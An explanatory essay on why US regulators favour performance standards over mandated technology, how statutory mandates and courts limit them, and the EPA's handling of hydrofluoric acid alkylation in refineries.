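# Why regulators set performance standards instead of requiring safer technology, and how their legal mandates limit them

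## What regulators can require: results, methods or plans

Safety regulation uses law to make firms reduce the harm that their products and operations do to workers, customers and neighbours. Most of it consists of rules that government agencies write. What an agency chooses to require determines whether the government or the firm picks the safety technology. The agency can name the equipment that a firm must install. It can set a result, such as a limit on what a chimney emits, and let the firm decide how to meet it. It can require the firm to study its own dangers and write a plan for dealing with them, or it can impose none of these requirements and hold the firm responsible for any accident.

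An agency rarely has full freedom to make this choice, because a legislature decides what the agency may do and courts decide whether it has kept within those limits.

### From statute to rule to court

A US agency's statutory mandate is the set of powers and duties that Congress gives it, by statute, over a particular subject. No agency has a general power to make things safer. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch*, an agency may write and enforce binding rules if it stays within what Congress delegated and follows the proper procedure.

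Some mandates are broad. The LSU Law Center's *Notice-and-Comment Rule Making* gives the example of a statute that directs the Food and Drug Administration to prevent the sale of food packed under insanitary conditions. The agency then has to turn "insanitary" into something an inspector can check, for instance a maximum number of insect parts in a pound of butter. Others are tight: in a 2007 energy statute, Congress had the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set yearly volumes of renewable fuel, but only within strict limits. Congress sometimes fixes even the type of rule, and the agency must then use that type where another would suit the problem better, as the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) points out. (The National Academies advise the US government on science and engineering.)

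The procedure for making rules comes mostly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites public comments. It then issues a final rule, explaining its reasons and how it weighed the comments. For rules with an economic effect above $100 million a year, most agencies must also estimate costs and benefits and submit the estimate to a White House office for review. All this takes time. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021) notes that an agency must go through the same notice and comment to amend or repeal a rule as to create one. A rule that requires a particular valve therefore stays in force until the agency repeats the process, even if better valves become available.

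Anyone affected by the final rule can challenge it in court, where judges ask whether the agency had the legal authority to issue it and whether the policy is reasonable. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) distinguishes these two questions. Suppose an agency requires a certain valve on chemical tanks. It loses on authority if Congress gave it no power over tanks. Even if it has that power, it can lose because it ignored good evidence that a cheaper valve works equally well. Lawyers call the review of reasonableness "arbitrary and capricious" or "hard look" review.

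Agencies used to have a large advantage in disputes over their legal authority. Under Chevron deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 case, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable agency interpretation. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine on June 28, 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and told judges to interpret statutes themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. Earlier in that case, an appeals court had found the statute ambiguous and sided with the National Marine Fisheries Service because the agency's reading was reasonable, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024). A reasonable reading is no longer enough if the judge thinks another is better, so an agency that relies on vague wording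 to require a particular technology runs a bigger risk than it did in 2023.

Presidents have also gained more control over what agencies do. On June 29, 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court overturned the precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies from being fired at will. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules FTC Commissioner Can Be Fired* (2026), the ruling will probably affect the Consumer Product Safety Commission, among others.

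### Four types of rule

People who write and study rules use dozens of overlapping labels for them. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts rules by two distinctions. A committee he sat on adopted the scheme in the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*.

One way to classify rules is by whether they require means or ends. A rule about means requires a particular action, such as installing equipment or carrying out an inspection, while a rule about ends requires an outcome without specifying how to achieve it.

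Rules also differ in how much of the problem they cover. Most are narrow and deal with a single cause of the harm. The US road safety agency, for example, has hundreds of vehicle standards on matters such as lighting, braking and stability, each addressing one contributor to road deaths. Its fuel economy rules are broad. They set the average fuel economy that a carmaker's whole fleet must reach, which is the result the government cares about, and do not regulate engine size, weight or aerodynamics.

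The two distinctions together give four types of rule. The table shows an example of each that an agency might write for a hypothetical waterworks. The waterworks disinfects drinking water with chlorine, which it stores as a pressurized liquid in one large tank near houses. Chlorine that escapes turns into a poisonous gas. The rules and their numbers are invented.

| Type of rule | What it commands | What it covers | The rule for the tank |
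|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard | An action | One cause | The operator shall fit a spring-loaded shut-off valve to the outlet pipe and inspect it every 90 days. |
| Performance standard | A result | One cause | If the outlet pipe breaks, the flow of chlorine shall stop within ten seconds, as a yearly test shall show. |
| Management-based rule | An action | The whole problem | The operator shall list every way in which chlorine could escape, write a plan to reduce each risk, carry it out and revise it every three years. |
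| General duty | A result | The whole problem | The operator shall prevent any escape of chlorine that could injure people. |

The National Academies call these four micro-means, micro-ends, macro-means and macro-ends. The plainer names in the table are also common, but some professionals call management plans "performance-based."

The design standard is the easiest to enforce because an inspector only has to check whether the tank has the valve. The federal bureau that oversees offshore oil and gas had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities when the National Academies studied it, and they could make over 20,000 inspections a year because so much of the work was going down a checklist. Writing the standard is harder, because the agency has to know enough about all the tanks it regulates to be confident that the valve will suit them.

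Under the performance standard, the operator might buy that valve, buy a different one or redesign the pipework. The inspector has no reason to care which, provided the flow stops in time. Regulators often like this arrangement, but the agency has to be able to measure the result.

The management-based rule requires the people who run the waterworks to look for its weak points, on the premise that they know them better than any official does. It does not specify a valve or a number of seconds. Inspectors then have to judge whether the analysis is any good, which takes a different kind of inspector. The US pipeline regulator has struggled to hire and keep such people, partly because industry pays better. Britain's offshore regulator employs a relatively large expert staff because operators there must submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably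 safe in a stated use) and satisfy the regulator before work begins. Without that sort of scrutiny, the plan can become mere paperwork. Offshore workers use the term "pencil-whipping" for thick documentation that has little to do with what happens on the platform.

A general duty gives an inspector nothing definite to check in advance, because the penalty normally follows the accident. The best-known American example is employers' duty to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The threat of a penalty can lead a firm to take precautions that no rule-writer would have thought of. It has less effect on a firm whose managers believe an accident will never happen, or on one that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

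### Where the types shade into each other

In practice, regulators combine the four approaches. US pipeline operators must protect steel pipe against corrosion with a low-voltage current. This is a design standard for a cause of pipe failure that engineers understand well. To prevent bursts, the regulator gives a formula for the highest safe pressure and lets the designer trade off steel type against wall thickness. Damage from digging depends heavily on who lives and works near the pipe, so the operator must join a call-before-you-dig scheme and write its own prevention programme.

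A single rule can also be hard to classify. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, describe pure design standards and pure performance standards as the ends of a spectrum on which agencies choose a point. In their example, a rule could require a railway to keep trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep it at least three feet from the track. Both rules set a result without specifying how to achieve it, but the first leaves the railway a lot of discretion and the second leaves very little. An agency can also loosen a design standard with an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it can prove that the method works as well.

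Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, quote a Federal Aviation Administration joke that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." They also quote a 1988 court opinion that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule requiring headlights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that infrared equipment might one day do the job more cheaply. That is a fair objection, but until such equipment is cheaper, carmakers would install headlights under either rule.

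The test is one of two features of performance standards that matter for what follows. Montgomery and colleagues, following a 1980 analysis by Hemenway, split a performance standard into a requirement, a criterion and a test. For the chlorine tank, the requirement is that the flow stops after a break, the criterion is ten seconds, and the test is the yearly trial. An operator who knows the date of the trial can service the valve the day before and neglect it for the rest of the year, so the tank would pass even though the neighbours would be no safer for eleven months out of twelve.

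Engine makers have twice done something close to this. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash) describes how manufacturers of heavy diesel engines in the 1990s programmed them to meet the EPA's limits at the speeds and torques used in the official test. On the road, the trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which help to form harmful ozone. Volkswagen later did the same with its diesel cars for nearly seven years. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times the permitted level on the road. A test can also go wrong without any cheating. Packaging that children reliably can't open may also be too hard for many adults to open, if nobody tests for that.

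Testing is even harder when a standard is meant to prevent rare disasters. A monitor in a smokestack can measure emissions continuously, but no one would break the pipe on a full chlorine tank as a test. The test has to use a harmless gas and a simulated break, so the result is only a prediction of what would happen in an accident. Coglianese and colleagues report that participants in their workshop of regulators and academics expected performance standards to cause more trouble in such cases.

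The other feature is strictness, which can leave firms with only one way to comply. In 2007 the EPA cut its limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel engines by nearly 90 percent. On paper, manufacturers could still choose their method, but most had to fit catalytic converters, which the National Academies describe as the only available means of meeting the limit at the time. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a talk to federal pipeline committees about the Academies' report, concluded that when firms can reach a required end in only one way, a rule about ends gives them no more flexibility than a rule about means. If the agency cut the ten seconds for the chlorine tank to one, and only one company made a valve that fast, it would in effect have chosen the valve. But if a rival brought out an equally fast valve the next year, the operator could buy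 it at once, whereas under a design standard the operator would need a waiver or an amended rule.

An agency can tighten the limit further, until no valve on sale meets it. A technology-forcing rule sets a standard that no product on the market can yet meet, with a deadline to make firms develop one that can.

A much simpler remedy than a faster valve would be for the waterworks to disinfect its water with sodium hypochlorite, the chemical in household bleach, and get rid of the chlorine tank. Engineers call this an inherently safer process, one that removes or shrinks a hazard instead of adding protections around it. An agency could require the change with a one-sentence design standard. If it doesn't, officials may have good reason to trust the operator's judgement over their own, or Congress may never have given them the power. The cause may also be regulatory capture, in which the regulated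 industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Outsiders would have trouble telling these explanations apart, because in each case the tank stays and a rule sets how quickly its valve must close.

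## Why regulators leave the method to the firm

When a US agency sets a result and leaves the method to the firm, it is following a presidential policy that dates from 1993. That September, President Clinton signed Executive Order 12866, which gives agencies general instructions for writing rules. It requires each agency, as far as is feasible, to "specify performance objectives" rather than the behaviour or manner of compliance that firms must adopt. The passage remains in the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (2025), the text as President Trump amended it in February 2025.

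Presidents of both parties have kept the policy. Under George W. Bush, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews draft rules, called performance standards "generally superior" to the alternatives, according to Coglianese in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. President Obama repeated Clinton's instruction almost word for word in an order published in the Federal Register (2011). OIRA's parent agency, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), has also told agencies to prefer performance standards because firms that can choose their method can reach the objective at lower cost, in guidance that environmental economist Lori Bennear and Coglianese quote in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*.

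The policy is still in force. On September 8, 2026, OIRA was still classifying draft rules under Clinton's order (*Executive Order Submissions Under Review*, 2026). Trump's amendment extended the order to independent agencies such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The budget office's main guidance on comparing the costs and benefits of rules has changed more often. OMB (2003) issued it as Circular A-4, the Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, and an order from the White House (2025) told OMB to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text. In April 2026 the Department of Transportation wrote the preference for performance objectives into its own procedures, under which its rules should specify them "when appropriate" (Federal Register, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures*, 2026).

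Agencies still have considerable discretion to require a particular technology. The preference for performance standards applies only where one is feasible and the law permits it. Obama's order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a waterworks that would rather choose its own valve can complain to OIRA but can't sue the agency for ignoring the preference.

Agencies use performance standards less than the policy might suggest. Coglianese and colleagues heard several reasons at their 2002 workshop: inspectors are used to checklists, results can be hard to measure, and legislators wrote many of the existing statutes expecting the agency to write design standards.

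The policy also rests mostly on theory. Several people at the workshop thought performance standards were probably better in the vast majority of situations, but they admitted that they had little evidence for this. When Bennear and Coglianese wrote their essay, after Obama's order, they knew of no study that had systematically compared the costs and benefits of the two approaches on the same problem. The theoretical argument has five premises:

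1. The firm knows its own plant better than the regulator does.
2. The cheapest safe method differs from plant to plant.
3. A rule that names a method discourages people from developing better ones.
4. The regulator can measure whether the firm has achieved the result.
5. If the firm falls short, the regulator can correct it before anyone suffers serious harm.

A regulator that cannot measure the result and correct failures in time could have good reason to require a particular technology, even if it accepts this section's arguments about knowledge, cost and innovation. It would not know whether the firm's own choice was working.

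### Who knows the plant

The people who run a plant know things about it that an inspector won't pick up in a short visit, such as which valve sticks in cold weather. They also know more about their options. Coglianese's Volkswagen essay gives the example of a carmaker that has to reduce exhaust emissions. It can change the fuel mixture or the compression ratio, make the car smaller and lighter, add pollution control devices, or combine these. A regulator who required the same method for every car would probably make some cars needlessly expensive, and the method might not work well on others.

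This argument is weaker for small firms. A large chemical company has safety engineers who can compare methods, while a small one may have to hire a consultant to learn its options. Coglianese and colleagues report that some firms would rather have the regulator tell them exactly what to do. Governments and trade associations sometimes help such firms by publishing voluntary codes of practice. These codes mostly list particular methods, so a small firm that follows one does much the same as it would under a design standard.

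Even a large firm knows most about events that happen often. An agency that investigates every leak in the industry may understand major leaks better than an operator that has never had one.

A firm can also misuse what it knows, or fool itself. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion," in which a company interprets its own safety models in whatever way favors its preferred approach. Outsiders may not be able to correct it, because fewer people can follow the analysis as it becomes more complicated. The agency is then more likely to accept the company's analysis or rely on consultants.

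### What the choice saves

To illustrate the cost argument, suppose two chemical plants must guard against the same kind of leak. Technology X would cost $100,000 at plant A but $400,000 at plant B, where the pipes run under a building. Plant B could get the same protection from method Y for $150,000.

| Costs in thousands of dollars | Plant A | Plant B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule requires technology X | 100 (uses X) | 400 (uses X) | 500 |
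| The rule sets the result | 100 (uses X) | 150 (uses Y) | 250 |

Setting the result halves the total cost and protects the neighbours of both plants equally well. The regulator could get the same saving by requiring X at plant A and Y at plant B, but it would have to know what each method costs at each plant, and managers who dislike the coming rule have a reason to exaggerate those costs. Under a performance standard, the manager of plant B will choose Y without being told to, because it is cheaper.

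The saving depends on Y protecting people as well as X does, and somebody has to pay to check that it does. If the tests on Y cost more than $250,000, requiring X at both plants would have been cheaper. One participant in the 2002 workshop feared that a government might have to monitor each firm so closely that it would be "essentially running everything again."

A rule that only one method can meet saves nothing compared with requiring that method. Bennear and Coglianese point out that OMB has told agencies it is "misleading and inappropriate" to call such a rule a performance standard.

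For some kinds of pollution, regulators can save even more by letting results vary from firm to firm. Bennear and Coglianese explain that an ordinary performance standard holds every firm to the same limit, although one firm may be able to cut its emissions far more cheaply than another. A tax on each ton of pollution, or a system of permits that firms can buy and sell, shifts more of the cleanup to the firms that can do it cheaply, so total costs can fall without an increase in total pollution. This works if the public is affected the same way whichever plant the pollution comes from. It doesn't work for explosions or poisonous leaks, because extra safety at one plant doesn't protect people who live next to another.

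Supporters of performance standards have sometimes claimed that the standards also save legal fees, because firms have less reason to fight a flexible rule. Coglianese rejects this claim in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). The EPA has issued many performance standards for emissions, and both businesses and environmental groups have repeatedly sued it over them. They disagreed about how much pollution to allow, and letting firms choose their method doesn't resolve that disagreement.

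### Room for new methods

When the law requires a particular valve, an engineer who invents a better one will find few customers. Investors can foresee this, so the better valve may never get built. A performance standard removes this obstacle. Montgomery and colleagues, who want agencies to use more performance standards, give two examples from transport. The Federal Aviation Administration lets the means of compliance change along with technology and market conditions. When they wrote, the Federal Railroad Administration was amending its passenger safety rules to make them more compatible with high-speed trains.

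But a performance standard mainly encourages firms to find cheaper ways of meeting the limit. A firm that already meets it gains nothing under the rule by becoming safer. The workshop participants saw the same fault in design standards, and some suggested adding a fee for behaviour that increases risk, so that firms would save money by reducing risk further than the rule requires.

New methods can also fail, as they did on a national scale in New Zealand. Builders there used the freedom of a performance-based building code to switch to cheaper materials, which let the rain in, and many homes rotted. Coglianese's Volkswagen essay puts the number of leaking and mouldy buildings at up to nearly 90,000. Gill (2016), in *Regulatory Coherence*, picked building controls as his case study of a regulatory change that failed.

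New Zealand's 1992 building code required in general terms that roofs and outside walls keep out water that could cause damage. That requirement may have been too broad to give inspectors a good way to judge an unfamiliar kind of wall before the owners moved in. Bennear and Coglianese, relying on a study of the episode, say that the code set standards for durability and stability but not for weatherproofing, so builders could comply with materials that resisted rain badly. Their explanation is probably too simple, given the general requirement. Under either explanation, a design standard that named a proven type of wall would have prevented much of the damage, but it would also have made houses more expensive and kept out any new materials that worked.

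### Measuring the result

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a firm can defeat a measurement that looks straightforward. The engine software detected when a car was connected to laboratory emissions equipment and kept emissions low during the test. Afterwards, as Coglianese and Nash describe, it switched to settings that gave more power and better fuel economy.

US law already banned such "defeat devices," but regulators took years to find this one. According to Coglianese's Volkswagen essay, they found it only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road. The EPA had good reason to look sooner, because it had sued the makers of heavy truck engines over very similar behaviour in 1998. Those makers had agreed to pay $83 million, then a record for the agency.

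Volkswagen's deception cost the company far more, $14.7 billion in one judgment. Montgomery and colleagues recommend large penalties wherever firms are likely to cheat. To deter a firm that thinks only about money, though, a penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance that the regulator finds out. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Road tests would have raised the chance of detection, and they would have been cheap by comparison.

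Firms can also pass a test honestly and still put people in danger. The first US performance test for air bags used crash-test dummies the size of an average adult man. Carmakers designed air bags that passed and protected many people, but the bags inflated at a speed meant for a larger body and killed children and small adults in front seats in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. Coglianese's 2017 essay calls this mistake "tunnel vision", where the regulator measures one goal and firms achieve it at the expense of another that nobody is measuring. Child-resistant packaging had the same problem at first, because adults who had struggled to open an aspirin bottle left it open afterwards, which made it easier for children to poison themselves.

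In all these cases the regulator could at least have run a better test, but with rare disasters there may be almost nothing to measure. Suppose forty similar plants operate for ten years, or 400 plant-years, without a disaster. If each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, the probability of this clean record is 0.9999^400, or about 96 percent. If the yearly risk is ten times as high, at 1 in 1,000, the probability is 0.999^400, which is still about 67 percent.

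The clean record is therefore little help in judging which risk is the true one. A regulator who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance of the lower risk at about 59 percent. Even if the higher risk were the true one, the regulator would have to watch all forty plants for about 75 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one disaster. Industry representatives who point to ten years without a disaster may be right that their plants are safe, but the record is weak evidence for it. Accident data from oil refineries have the same problem.

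Regulators can use computer models to predict how well a plant would cope with an accident, but Coglianese and colleagues describe weaknesses in this approach. Nobody can simulate every way a rare accident might unfold, and modellers have to make assumptions about, for example, how people will react to a fire alarm. The plant or building may also change after the modellers have finished. Some workshop participants still thought formal risk estimates were most useful when there was little data, since the agency has to decide under uncertainty anyway.

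A second substitute is to count smaller warning events. A nuclear power plant that keeps shutting down unexpectedly may not be endangering anyone, but the shutdowns suggest that something is wrong, and unlike disasters, they happen often enough to count. One agency represented at the workshop reviewed such indicators periodically and gave each firm a risk level. After two "risky" ratings in a row, it asked the firm to propose corrections, and it took more and more control of facilities whose risk level rose. This is better than waiting for a disaster, but it works only if the warning events are connected to the disaster the regulator fears. Because there are few disasters to study, regulators partly have to guess whether they are.

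### Correcting failures in time

A regulator can accept imperfect measurement if it can correct mistakes before they do much damage. For instance, if a limit on an ordinary pollutant turns out to be too loose, the agency can tighten it the next year. Some people will have breathed worse air in the meantime, but the harm builds up gradually enough for the agency to limit it.

Even then, the delay can cause harm. Coglianese and Nash cite an estimate that excess pollution from the truck engines of the 1990s may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths. Regulators also took years to require that adults be able to open child-resistant packaging.

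For rare disasters, the regulator's first clear warning may be the disaster itself. In the example of the forty plants, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 33 percent at the higher risk and about 4 percent at the lower. After a disaster, a regulator who had thought the two risks equally likely should be nearly 90 percent sure that the higher one is correct. But that evidence comes too late to protect the people who lived next to the plant. Regulators have the same problem with any technology whose first serious failure could be catastrophic, as some people believe of advanced AI.

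Suppose that method Y, which everyone believed to be as good as technology X, in fact leaves plant B with a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000, where X would have left 1 in 10,000. Choosing Y saved $250,000, but it adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a disaster over ten years. If a disaster would cost more than about $28 million, the added expected loss is greater than the saving. Ten years without a disaster at forty plants like this one would not have been enough to reveal the mistake.

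The workshop participants similarly suggested that design standards might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technologies work well. If engineers have no proven technology, the regulator may do more harm than good by requiring a particular one. If they do have one, the freedom to choose something else is worth less, because each alternative must be shown to be as safe.

### How design standards fail

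Design standards also fail, and supporters of performance standards are right to ask for a comparison with design standards as they work in practice. Coglianese concedes in a 2017 essay that gaming, fraud, conflict and tunnel vision can arise under any type of rule, although performance standards may make some of them more likely.

Safety rules often become obsolete because agencies are slow to amend them. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, used to require that fuel tanks made since January 1973 be designed so that nobody could fill them beyond 95 percent of capacity in normal use. It dropped the requirement as unnecessary and outdated in February 2026, after an outside group petitioned for the change (FMCSA, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Fuel Tank Overfill Restriction*, 2026). The rule set a narrow result and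 let tank makers decide how to achieve it, so performance standards can also become obsolete if they regulate a small enough detail. A rule that prescribed a particular valve would probably have become obsolete sooner.

Another failure of design standards is box-ticking. An inspector who finds the required valve on the chlorine tank will record the waterworks as compliant, even if the staff have never practised what to do when the valve jams. Workshop participants also described design standards as a possible "fig leaf" for the regulator's uncertainty, because nobody may have examined how much safety the required equipment provides. An agency writing a performance standard at least has to decide how much safety it wants.

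A design standard doesn't solve the problem of the forty plants either. If the regulator had required technology X everywhere, ten clean years would be equally weak evidence that X was any good. The regulator would have to rely on engineering evidence, such as laboratory tests of X and experience with similar equipment. But it would have to be convinced only once, about one technology, and then check that every plant had installed and maintained it, whereas under a performance standard it must be convinced again for each method that a firm chooses.

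This extra work may be worth doing when plants differ widely and many methods work well. The case for it is much weaker when one method eliminates the hazard. If the waterworks switches to bleach, an inspector can see that the chlorine tank is gone, and nobody has to estimate how often its valve would have failed.

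## A known safer process that is not required: hydrofluoric acid in refineries

Forty-three US oil refineries use hydrofluoric acid, which can escape as a poisonous cloud, to make part of their gasoline. Other refineries make the same product with less dangerous chemicals. The EPA knows about these safer processes and has legal power over how plants are designed, but it has never required refineries to give up the acid. In February 2026 it proposed to stop requiring existing refineries even to study the alternatives.

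### Removing a hazard or guarding against it

The text of that proposal, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), lists four ways to make a process inherently safer: minimise the dangerous substance, substitute another, moderate its use, or simplify the process. At the waterworks, the operator could keep less chlorine on site, switch to bleach, store the chlorine at lower pressure, or rebuild the pipework with fewer joints that could leak and fewer valves that staff could confuse.

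Other protections leave the hazard in place and guard against it. Passive measures, such as a blast wall or a dike around a tank, work without power or human action. Active measures, such as alarms and automatic shut-off valves, need energy and working parts. Procedural measures, such as a checklist for starting up a process, depend on people following them.

The EPA's order of preference puts inherently safer measures first, then passive, active and procedural ones, because chlorine that isn't on the site can't leak, whereas a checklist fails when an operator skips a line. But this order is only a presumption. A good shut-off valve would probably protect the neighbours better than cutting the chlorine stock by 5 percent, even though the cut counts as inherently safer.

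### Making gasoline with acid

When refineries break heavy oil into lighter fuels, they also produce gases whose molecules are too small for gasoline. A process called alkylation joins these molecules into larger ones, making a high-octane liquid that refiners blend into gasoline. The process needs a strong acid as a catalyst, which speeds up the reaction without becoming part of the product, so the refinery keeps a stock of acid circulating through the alkylation unit.

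Hydrofluoric acid does this job well, but it boils at about 67 degrees Fahrenheit, roughly room temperature, so a leak can form a cloud that the wind carries into the surrounding streets. EPA describes the chemical as lethal at 30 parts per million.

The agency also names three alternatives that refineries have successfully adopted. One is sulfuric acid, which burns skin and corrodes metal but boils at a far higher temperature than hydrofluoric acid, so most of a spill stays on the ground as liquid. The others are a solid catalyst and an ionic liquid, which is a salt that is liquid at low temperatures and hardly evaporates.

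### When a safer process is proven

A regulator considering requiring one of these alternatives would want to know how much experience refineries have with it. They have the most with sulfuric acid, which they have used for decades. The ionic liquid is much newer, and the EPA's evidence for it is an April 2021 announcement by Chevron that the world's first commercial unit had started up.

The alternative should also remove the danger rather than move it elsewhere. Sulfuric acid alkylation uses up much more acid, so the refinery has to send the spent acid away for treatment or build a plant to regenerate it. Sending it away puts more trucks on the road, which leads to more crashes, and some of them will spill acid. Switching to sulfuric acid removes the risk of a poisonous cloud, but the alkylation unit still contains flammable gases that can catch fire.

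Cost is the biggest obstacle. The EPA found estimates of $50 million to $900 million to modify or replace a hydrofluoric acid unit, so the low end may be for modifying a unit rather than replacing it. The wide range supports the argument that costs differ from plant to plant and that the owner knows them best.

The cost of switching to a safer process depends heavily on whether the plant already exists. A company designing a new refinery pays only the price difference between two kinds of unit, while the owner of an old one has to scrap equipment that still works. The EPA has said since 1995 that the best time to study safer technology is probably when a company designs a new process, and it cites a 2012 National Research Council report that reached the same conclusion.

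Sulfuric acid alkylation is very well proven for use in a new refinery. It would also work at an existing refinery, but someone has to decide whether the reduction in risk is worth the cost of conversion.

### What the EPA's rules have required

The EPA's power to regulate accidental releases comes from section 112(r)(7) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990. One paragraph lets the agency write rules to prevent these releases, including "design, equipment, work practice, and operational requirements", according to the federal regulatory agenda. Another directs it to issue "reasonable regulations" that prevent releases to the greatest extent practicable. Unlike the law on chemical plant security, the section does not forbid the regulator to require a particular measure.

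The EPA used this power in 1996 to create the Risk Management Program, which covered about 11,500 facilities in 2023. The rule is mainly management-based. Each facility must assess its hazards, run a prevention programme, prepare for emergencies and send the EPA a plan. The strictest level, Program 3, covers most refinery and chemical processes. Until 2017 the rule did not require anyone to analyse safer technologies, although the EPA had asked for comments on the idea in 1995.

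Since then the policy has changed with each administration:

| Rule | What it required on safer technology | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Paper, petroleum and chemical plants with Program 3 processes had to analyse safer alternatives and document whether inherently safer ones were practicable. | The EPA paused key provisions, and most never took effect. |
| 2019 | Nothing. | It rescinded the 2017 analysis. |
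| 2024 | Petroleum and chemical plants must do the analysis. Some, including every refinery with a hydrofluoric acid unit, must also assess practicability and adopt at least one protective measure. | Plants have until May 10, 2027, to comply. |
| 2026 (proposed) | Only new Program 3 processes would need an analysis. | The EPA has taken comments. |

The 2017 rule appeared in the Federal Register a week before President Obama left office. On February 28, a coalition of trade associations asked EPA to reconsider it, and by mid-March the agency had begun a reconsideration and delayed the rule by 90 days, according to EPA's page on the rule. A December 2019 rule then rescinded all of the 2017 rule's major accident prevention provisions, according to EPA.

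Even the 2024 rule does not require any refinery to replace its acid. After the assessment, a refinery must adopt one passive measure, one inherently safer measure, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces risk at least as much as a passive one would. A refinery could therefore comply by building a suitable barrier while keeping all its acid.

The EPA's cost estimate also shows that it did not expect every refinery to convert. It estimated that the protective measures would cost the 662 facilities required to adopt them a total of $1.7 billion over ten years. Converting only the 43 hydrofluoric acid refineries would cost $2.15 billion, even at the lowest figure of $50 million each.

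Trade associations petitioned against the 2024 rule as well. The Biden administration denied their petitions in December 2024, but the Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*. The new proposal followed on February 13, 2026 (EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule*).

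The proposal does not appear to be final yet. The EPA extended the comment period to May 11, 2026 (The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*). The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). On September 24, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the changes, still described them as proposed (*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*).

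The 2024 rule therefore remains law for now, and the deadline for complying with its safer-technology requirements is May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The EPA wants to finish the new rule before then, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Proposes Update to Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*.

More lawsuits are likely. Companies, states and environmental groups have challenged each version of the rule, and most of those cases are pending but dormant, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). This instability probably discourages conversion, because a manager who expects the next administration to reverse the rule has good reason to wait before spending several hundred million dollars.

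### Who should decide

The EPA presents its retreat in the 2026 proposal as a policy choice and does not claim that the law prevents it from doing more. The proposal affirms that both paragraphs of section 112(r)(7) allow the agency to require an analysis of safer technology. Whether it could also ban hydrofluoric acid from refineries is unsettled. The words "design" and "equipment" in the statute suggest that it could, but refiners would argue that a $900 million conversion is neither reasonable nor practicable, and since Loper Bright a court would interpret the statute without deferring to the agency. The proposal does not rely on this uncertainty.

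Its main reason is that owners and operators are "in the best position" to decide whether a safer process suits their plant. Owners know more about conversion costs, available space and the state of their equipment. But the proposal lists the safer processes, so owners have no special knowledge of whether those processes work.

Owners also have different interests from their neighbours. An owner weighing a $300 million conversion will count damage to its own refinery and the compensation it expects to pay. However well it knows the plant, it has no financial reason to count harm beyond what it could pay for before going bankrupt.

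The EPA adds that requiring companies to adopt practicable measures may discourage them from considering expensive ones. This is a weakness of the 2024 rule, because a refinery that must adopt whatever it judges practicable has a reason to judge that only cheap measures are. The EPA could avoid this problem by having independent engineers do the assessment, or by naming the required measure itself.

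Under the proposal, the EPA would instead concentrate on plants that have accidents or poor prevention programmes. It could inspect them and, if necessary, ask a court to order safer technology at a site. This is sensible for ordinary accidents, because the EPA considers a past accident one of the best predictors of future ones, but it is less useful where a plant's first serious accident could be a disaster.

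The EPA calls this approach "compliance- and performance-driven." The American Chemistry Council (2026), which represents chemical manufacturers, welcomed it as "performance-focused." But the approach sets no limit on how much acid may escape and no test of whether a refinery could contain a leak, so it is not a performance standard in the usual sense. Companies would welcome any cut in their costs, justified or not, so the industry's approval is not proof of regulatory capture.

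### What the accident figures show

The EPA cites accident records to justify leaving most plants alone. Accidents across the programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and at least 72 percent of the 662 facilities that would have to adopt protective measures had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023. A Chemistry Council official told a public hearing that unplanned releases by the industry group's members had fallen by 22 percent since 2017, The New Lede reported.

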